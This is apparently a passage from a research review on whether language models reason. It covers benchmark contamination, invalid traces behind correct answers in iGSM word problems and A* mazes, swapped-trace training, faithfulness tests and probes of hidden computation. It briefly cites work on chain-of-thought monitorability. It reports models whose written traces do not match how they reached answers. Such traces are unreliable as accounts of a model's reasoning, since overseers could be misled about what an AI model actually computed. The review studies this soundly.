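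Scores can also drop on altered problems because the original scores were inflated. More than half of the 100 original problems were already public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Shalyt and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by putting the original problem and its answer in the prompt. On the versions with superfluous ones added, this raised GPT-4o's score by 27 points and that of Nemotron Super, an open model from Nvidia, by 43.5. On harder alterations, the gains were only 5.1 and 6.8 points. Knowing the original answer therefore helps much more on the original problem and its closest copies than on the rest, so a drop between them may reflect memorized answers, weak reasoning or both.

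None of these controls directly tests whether an alteration makes the problem harder for someone who knows the rules. The simplest test would be to give the original and altered problems to people who know the rules, with the same time limit for both.

### What a stable score leaves open

A model's score can be stable because the model does equally badly on both versions of a problem, as it would if it were guessing. GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by less than one point when Meadows and colleagues renamed the variables or swapped the sides of the equations, but it was only 58% on the original problems.

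Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. GPT-4's average hardly moved under the same two alterations, but for 23.3% of the derivations it was right on some versions and wrong on others. It was right on every version of 64.7% and wrong on every version of 12.0%. Some of this variation may be randomness in GPT-4's output, which one could measure by asking it about the same version several times.

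A model that is robust to one alteration may not be robust to another. The encoders trained on two-equation derivations coped well with a replaced annotation, but several of them were sensitive to new variable names. Developers can also train a model on altered problems, since the program that generates the test can also generate training data. Shalyt and colleagues would welcome this, and argue that a model that improves on newly generated problems has gained a deeper understanding. It may have, but it could instead have learned to delete factors equal to 1 wherever they appear. Testing the model on an identity missing from the training data would reveal the difference, whereas reusing the same ten identities would not.

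## Whether a valid derivation shows how the model reached its answer

A valid derivation may not be faithful, because the model may have reached its answer without using the lines it wrote. The most detailed experiments on this use school word problems and mazes rather than algebra. As with algebra, the problem generators keep every correct intermediate step, so a program can check a model's whole trace. The models are transformers that learn to write steps followed by an answer. Nothing in their training forces the answer to depend on the steps, and the same is true of a language model that solves an algebra problem.

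The lesson applies most directly to models whose input still includes the problem as they generate each step. Such a model can get its answer directly from the problem and ignore the steps it has already written. Agarwal and colleagues' stepwise models could not do this, because they received only the previous line. If one of them received 20x + 6x and wrote 26x, it must have got 26x from that line. Even then, the derivation did not show how the model got from one line to the next.

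### Word problems with every dependency recorded

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created a generator of word problems called iGSM. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used it to compare answers with traces, and give this example, slightly reworded here:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
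- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

The facts are absurd because the generator draws them at random. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
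| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 | 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The problem doesn't explain how to compute the last two quantities, so the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs. The generator stores all these relations in a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. No path leads from the walruses to the question, so a solution can leave them out. The difficulty of a problem is its number of operations, which is five here because stating or copying a value also counts as an operation.

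The checker reads the trace and tests four things:

1. Every symbol has a definition before its first use.
2. Each quantity comes from exactly the inputs in the dependency graph.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

The second test compares the inputs, not their values. A step fails if the model adds the number of manatees per marsh, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea, even though both numbers are 21. Here the test is stricter than algebra, which would allow the substitution because the problem states that the two numbers are equal.

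The checker does not test which operations combine the inputs, so it passes some traces that a full check of the rules would reject. In another problem, an enclosure has 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with no bones and 1 lizard with 8 bones, so the total is 12 + 0 + 8 = 20. The model swapped the bone counts of the crocodiles and the lizard and got 12 + (7 × 8) + (1 × 0) = 68, or 22 modulo 23. The trace passed because the model had used the right six numbers and made no arithmetic error. Among problems with 20 operations, 132 wrong answers came with traces that passed, and 124 of these had mistakes of this kind.

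### The case that the model learned to reason

Ye and colleagues trained transformers about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only on iGSM problems. They offer three kinds of evidence that these models learned to reason.

The models solved longer problems than any in their training data. After training on problems with up to 15 operations, a model solved about 99% of new problems of that length and 76.8% of problems with 23 operations. A solution counted only if every step passed the checker. Memorized solution patterns can't explain these results, because the patterns in the test never appeared in training, and problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion possible patterns, even ignoring the numbers and names.

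The solutions were also almost always as short as possible, leaving out irrelevant quantities such as the walruses. Since the model writes its solution from beginning to end, Ye and colleagues conclude that it must have worked out beforehand which quantities it needed. As a third piece of evidence, they could read the list of necessary quantities from inside the network before the model had written any steps.

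### Correct answers after invalid steps

Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if its trace was valid too, so their scores can't show how often the two come apart. Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training with the same recipe and scored answers and traces separately, on 4,096 problems of each length:

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
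|---|---|---|
| 15 (longest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The model was trained only on valid traces. On problems of the same lengths as those in training, a correct answer almost always came with a valid trace, but this stopped being true as the problems got longer.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checker could not parse 352 of these traces, sometimes because of a small slip such as writing U for a quantity earlier called u. In 234, the model used a wrong quantity, but the quantity happened to have the right value or the model got the right result anyway. In another 119, it computed a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero. Most of the remaining errors canceled out or affected a quantity that the model never used again. None of the 750 traces failed because of an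 arithmetic error, and in 384 the checker found a fault only when it compared the trace with the problem.

The 31.6% figure depends on how strict the checker is. It would fall to about 17% if we counted every unparseable trace as valid. The figure also depends on the arithmetic, because zeros are common modulo 23 and wipe out earlier mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues' polynomials have only positive coefficients, so a wrong coefficient would rarely disappear this way.

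The share of correct answers with invalid traces also depends on the trained model. Puduppully and colleagues' model gave both a correct answer and a valid trace on 39.7% of the 23-operation problems, far below the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues had reported. The share must have been lower in Ye and colleagues' model, because it would be at most 23.2% even if that model had answered all the other problems correctly with invalid traces. But Puduppully and colleagues' result was not specific to one training run. The share was about 32% in a second run and 29% in a run with twice as much training.

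### Training on traces from other problems

If a model depends on the content of its trace, it should do badly when that content is useless. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on problems with correct answers but traces taken from unrelated problems. In one test problem, each bass has 11 of one kind of bone, each shark has the same number of another kind, and the task is to find how many bones a shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, then gave the correct answer, 11.

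They trained other models on partly shuffled traces. Here they replaced the first sentences of each trace with a block of the same tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a model reads) in random order. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
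| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, only the answer | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model's 82% comes mostly from short problems. Nearly half the problems in that test have four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of them. Its accuracy was 66% at eight operations and 30% at eleven. Beyond the training range, it did barely better than a program that always answers 0, which would be right about 15% of the time. The model trained without traces did slightly better at every length in the table, so the swapped traces did not help. The network solved short problems internally and wrote an irrelevant trace before giving the answer.

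None of the shuffled traces passed the checker, yet shuffling 10% of the sentences barely reduced accuracy. One reason may be that the first sentences of a trace often just repeat numbers from the problem. With 30% shuffled, the model was much less accurate but still did far better than the model without traces. In one example, it wrote an unreadable block and then used two correct values from it, 13 and 22, in ordinary sentences. The block was not a valid derivation, but it seems to have stored intermediate results.

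A trace can be useless to the model that writes it, or useful to the model but unreadable to a person. Checking whether the answer is correct cannot distinguish these cases.

### Whether short solutions are evidence of planning

Puduppully and colleagues doubt that the short solutions show planning, because every trace in the training data was as short as possible. They trained another model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, this model computed an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unnecessary quantities. Only 40% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. In 38% of the problems, every quantity was needed, so computing them all still produced a minimal trace.

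The model trained on longer traces did better on the hardest problems. It answered 68.7% correctly, and a second run scored 67.0%, while the models trained on minimal traces scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. Training on longer traces may have prepared it for longer problems.

The questions are another reason for doubt. Every training problem asks for the one quantity that nothing else depends on, such as the number of organs per marsh, so the necessary quantities are always the ones that lead to the end of the chain. A model could learn to follow the chain to its end without using the question.

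To separate the two, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. If the question is about salivary glands, for instance, the numbers of organs are no longer needed. The model tended to compute such quantities anyway. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities it computed belonged to the original chain, although quantities from that chain made up only 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available.

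But this happened in a minority of cases. On problems with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions that included unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. A model that always computed the whole chain would have added steps to nearly every solution. The results suggest that the model took the question into account, but less reliably than its performance on ordinary problems had implied.

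### Search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had earlier done similar experiments with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model has to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then a path from a start cell to a goal cell.

A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps left, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, and it explores the cell with the lowest total. If the start is (1, 1) and the goal is (3, 2), the cells (2, 1) and (1, 0) are both one step from the start. The first is at least two steps from the goal, for a total of 3, and the second is at least four, for a total of 5, so A* explores (2, 1) first. Each line of the trace records a cell that the algorithm has added to the list or explored, along with its step count and estimate.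 A checker replays these operations and rejects the trace if, for example, it includes a wall or a cell that was never on the list.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models trained on mazes without loops, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The last column gives the results on cave-like mazes, which were not in any model's training data.

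| Training mazes | Traces in training | Mazes of the same type solved | Valid traces among these | Caves solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The swapped traces came from other mazes, and models trained on them did at least as well as models trained on correct traces in all but one of the comparisons with mazes of the same or a similar type. As in the word problems, correct answers were less likely to have valid traces when the problems were harder. In a separate experiment with fewer training mazes, 87.9% of the solved mazes within the training range had valid traces, compared with 51.8% of the solved mazes that needed the longest searches.

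They then trained the models further by trial and error (reinforcement learning), rewarding correct solutions. For the model trained on correct traces with random walls, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, accuracy rose by about ten points and validity stayed near 98%. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't always make traces less valid, but it doesn't ensure that they stay valid. This matters for language models because, as Puduppully and colleagues note, prominent published methods such as those behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero reward the answer rather than the content of the steps.

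### Why the two studies disagree

Within the training range, swapped traces raised accuracy on mazes without loops from 10.0% to 83.3% but lowered it on word problems from 87.6% to 81.7%. Outside that range, maze models trained on swapped traces often beat those trained on normal ones, while the accuracy of the word-problem model trained on swapped traces fell almost to chance.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar problems were hard in different ways. The caves have a different layout but the same grid size, whereas longer word problems need more successive calculations. A transformer can do only a limited number of these before it writes the next token, so if a problem is long enough, it has to write down relevant intermediate results.

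The form of the answer may also matter. The answer to a word problem is a single number, but a path through a maze has many steps, and the model can work out each step after writing the previous one. A maze model with a useless trace can therefore spread its computation over the steps of the path. Giving the swapped maze models mazes that need longer searches would test this directly, but Valmeekam and colleagues report that test only for a model trained on correct traces.

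Valmeekam and colleagues' experiment with a larger model fits the word-problem results better. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from general text, on 50,000 mazes without loops. It solved 99.7% of new ones after training on paths alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On a type of maze with longer corridors, the corresponding scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Correct traces helped, but swapped traces were slightly worse than none. On both types, every correct answer from the model trained on correct traces also had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those from the small models, and swapped traces did little harm. But they no longer gave the large benefit that was the most surprising result in the small models. Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included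 maze problems, which would explain why it needed so little help.

### Validity is not faithfulness

None of these experiments rules out reasoning in a model that writes an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not measure faithfulness and that their results on small models don't show how frontier systems behave. The swapped model solved short problems correctly, so it must have computed the answers somewhere. The shuffled traces suggest that an invalid trace can reflect part of the model's actual computation.

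A model can also write a correct search and then give an answer that did not come from it. In about 8% of the outputs of the model trained on mazes without loops, the search followed all the rules of A*, but the model then wrote a different path from the one it had found. Valmeekam and colleagues count these traces as invalid because of the mismatch.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from such results in *Position* that researchers should stop describing traces as a model's thoughts. They point out that a model may write "aha" without the sudden change of mind that the word signals in a person. They object to treating the text as an explanation for human readers, but not to research on how the text helps the model. They also exclude calls to external tools, since these have effects outside the model. That exception is important in algebra. When Ünsal and colleagues' symbolic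 engine carries out each action that the model proposes, the recorded steps are how the system reached the integral, although the reasons for choosing each action remain hidden.

Nwadike and colleagues propose levels of evidence for claims that a model reasons:

| Level | What researchers report | Example from algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy of the answers | Lample and Charton's integration scores |
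| 1 | Answers with steps that nobody has checked | A language model's worked solution, marked only on its result |
| 2 | Answers with a measured share of valid steps | Agarwal and colleagues' full-proof accuracy |

At level 2, they recommend both the share of traces with no invalid step and the average share of valid steps per trace. The second measure differs slightly from step accuracy. If one trace has two steps, both wrong, and another has eight, all correct, step accuracy is 80%, but the average per trace is 50%.

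Since even level 2 does not settle whether a derivation is faithful, they also recommend changing a step and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The intervention faithfulness rate is the average share of such changes that have the expected effect. In algebra, one could give a model the problem (2x + 3x) × 4 + (x + 2x) × 2 and the line 5x × 4 + 3x × 2, then change 5x to 6x. A model that relies on the line should now answer 30x. If it still answers 26x, it did not get the answer from that line.

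This test can also be misleading. A model that detects the error in 6x, returns to the original problem and correctly derives 26x would get the same low score as a model that never used the line. Agarwal and colleagues' models receive only the altered line, so they would pass easily if they could do the arithmetic, but passing would not show how they multiply.

Another recommended test is whether a model does more work on harder problems. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the length of each trace with the length of the actual A* search. For mazes without loops, the kind the model had trained on, the two had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. For grids with random walls, the correlation was 0.02, so longer traces were not a sign of harder problems.

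### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can reveal work that never appears in a trace. Ye and colleagues looked for such work with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from the activations while the model stays fixed. If a probe succeeds on the trained model but fails on an untrained network, the trained model's activations probably contain that information.

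In the manatee problem, one probe would have to predict that the number of ilea is necessary and the number of walruses is not. On problems with 15 operations, this probe was right for 99.8% of quantities before the model began writing its solution. Other probes could predict which quantities the model had already computed, their values, and which ones it could compute next.

The probes also helped explain mistakes. When Ye and colleagues changed the question, models sometimes computed quantities that were no longer needed. One set of harder problems produced 1,280 of these quantities, and the probe had classified 1,018 of them as necessary before the model wrote the first line of its solution. Most of these mistakes therefore began in the model's plan rather than in the writing. A trace could show that a step was unnecessary, but not that the error predated the trace.

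These results partly answer the objection that the model just follows the chain to its end. After the question changed, the probe was still 93.4% accurate on 15-operation problems when the question came after the facts, and 98.5% accurate when it came before them. So the activations contained information about what the new question required, although less reliably than before.

However, a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information, because the activations might contain it only as a by-product. The connection between the probe's errors and the model's mistakes makes this less likely, but both could have a common cause. A stronger test is to change the activations that represent "necessary" and see whether the model adds or drops the corresponding step, just as one can change a written line to test whether the answer depends on it.

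The models also computed things they did not need to write down. Before the question appeared, probes could identify with about 99% accuracy which quantities depended on which, even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. The training traces never listed these dependencies. Such unwritten work matters more as newer language models do more reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text.

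### What it would mean to know a rule

A complete list of what a probe can predict would not show whether a model knows a rule of algebra. In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) call a rule abstract if it does not refer to particular inputs. "Copy any input" is abstract, even for a system that can read only the letters a and b, but "replace a with a and b with b" is not, because it refers to those two letters.

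They object to the common inference that a model has learned a rule because it succeeds at a task that follows the rule. This inference assumes that the model would fail without the rule, which researchers rarely test. In algebra, a model that turns 2x + 3x into 5x might have learned that ax + bx = (a + b)x for any a and b. But if no coefficient is larger than 8, a table of 64 sums would give the same results. A similarly limited multiplication table may explain why Agarwal and colleagues' models did badly on larger coefficients.

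A model may still answer correctly after variables are renamed without using a general rule about variables. A network represents each symbol as a list of numbers, and it may treat a new letter correctly because that letter's list resembles a familiar letter's.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tested this with T5, a transformer trained on general text. They taught it to copy sequences made from one set of letters and reverse sequences made from another, then tested it with the two sets switched. T5 copied 75% of the sequences correctly and reversed 72% correctly. When it only had to judge whether one sequence was a copy or a reversal of another, it got every case wrong after the switch, apparently because it had learned to go by the letters. Accuracy rose to at least 94% on both tasks when 1% of the training examples had the sets switched. But T5 never got above 30% at detecting repeated letters,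 even when 10% of the training examples were switched.

They suggest that writing helps because the model can use the text as memory. To copy a sequence, it can look at the first position, write whatever letter is there and move on to the next. It can choose the position without a rule about particular letters. When it has to give a verdict at once, it must do all of this internally. If they are right, the yes-or-no tasks that Meadows and colleagues gave their encoders may have underestimated what transformers can do when they write out a derivation.

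On this view, the network and the text together can follow the rule even if the network alone does not contain it. The text serves as the memory, and the network is the processor that reads and changes it. A model that multiplies out one bracket, writes the result and then reads it back to collect like terms could work this way, and its written lines would then be part of the computation.
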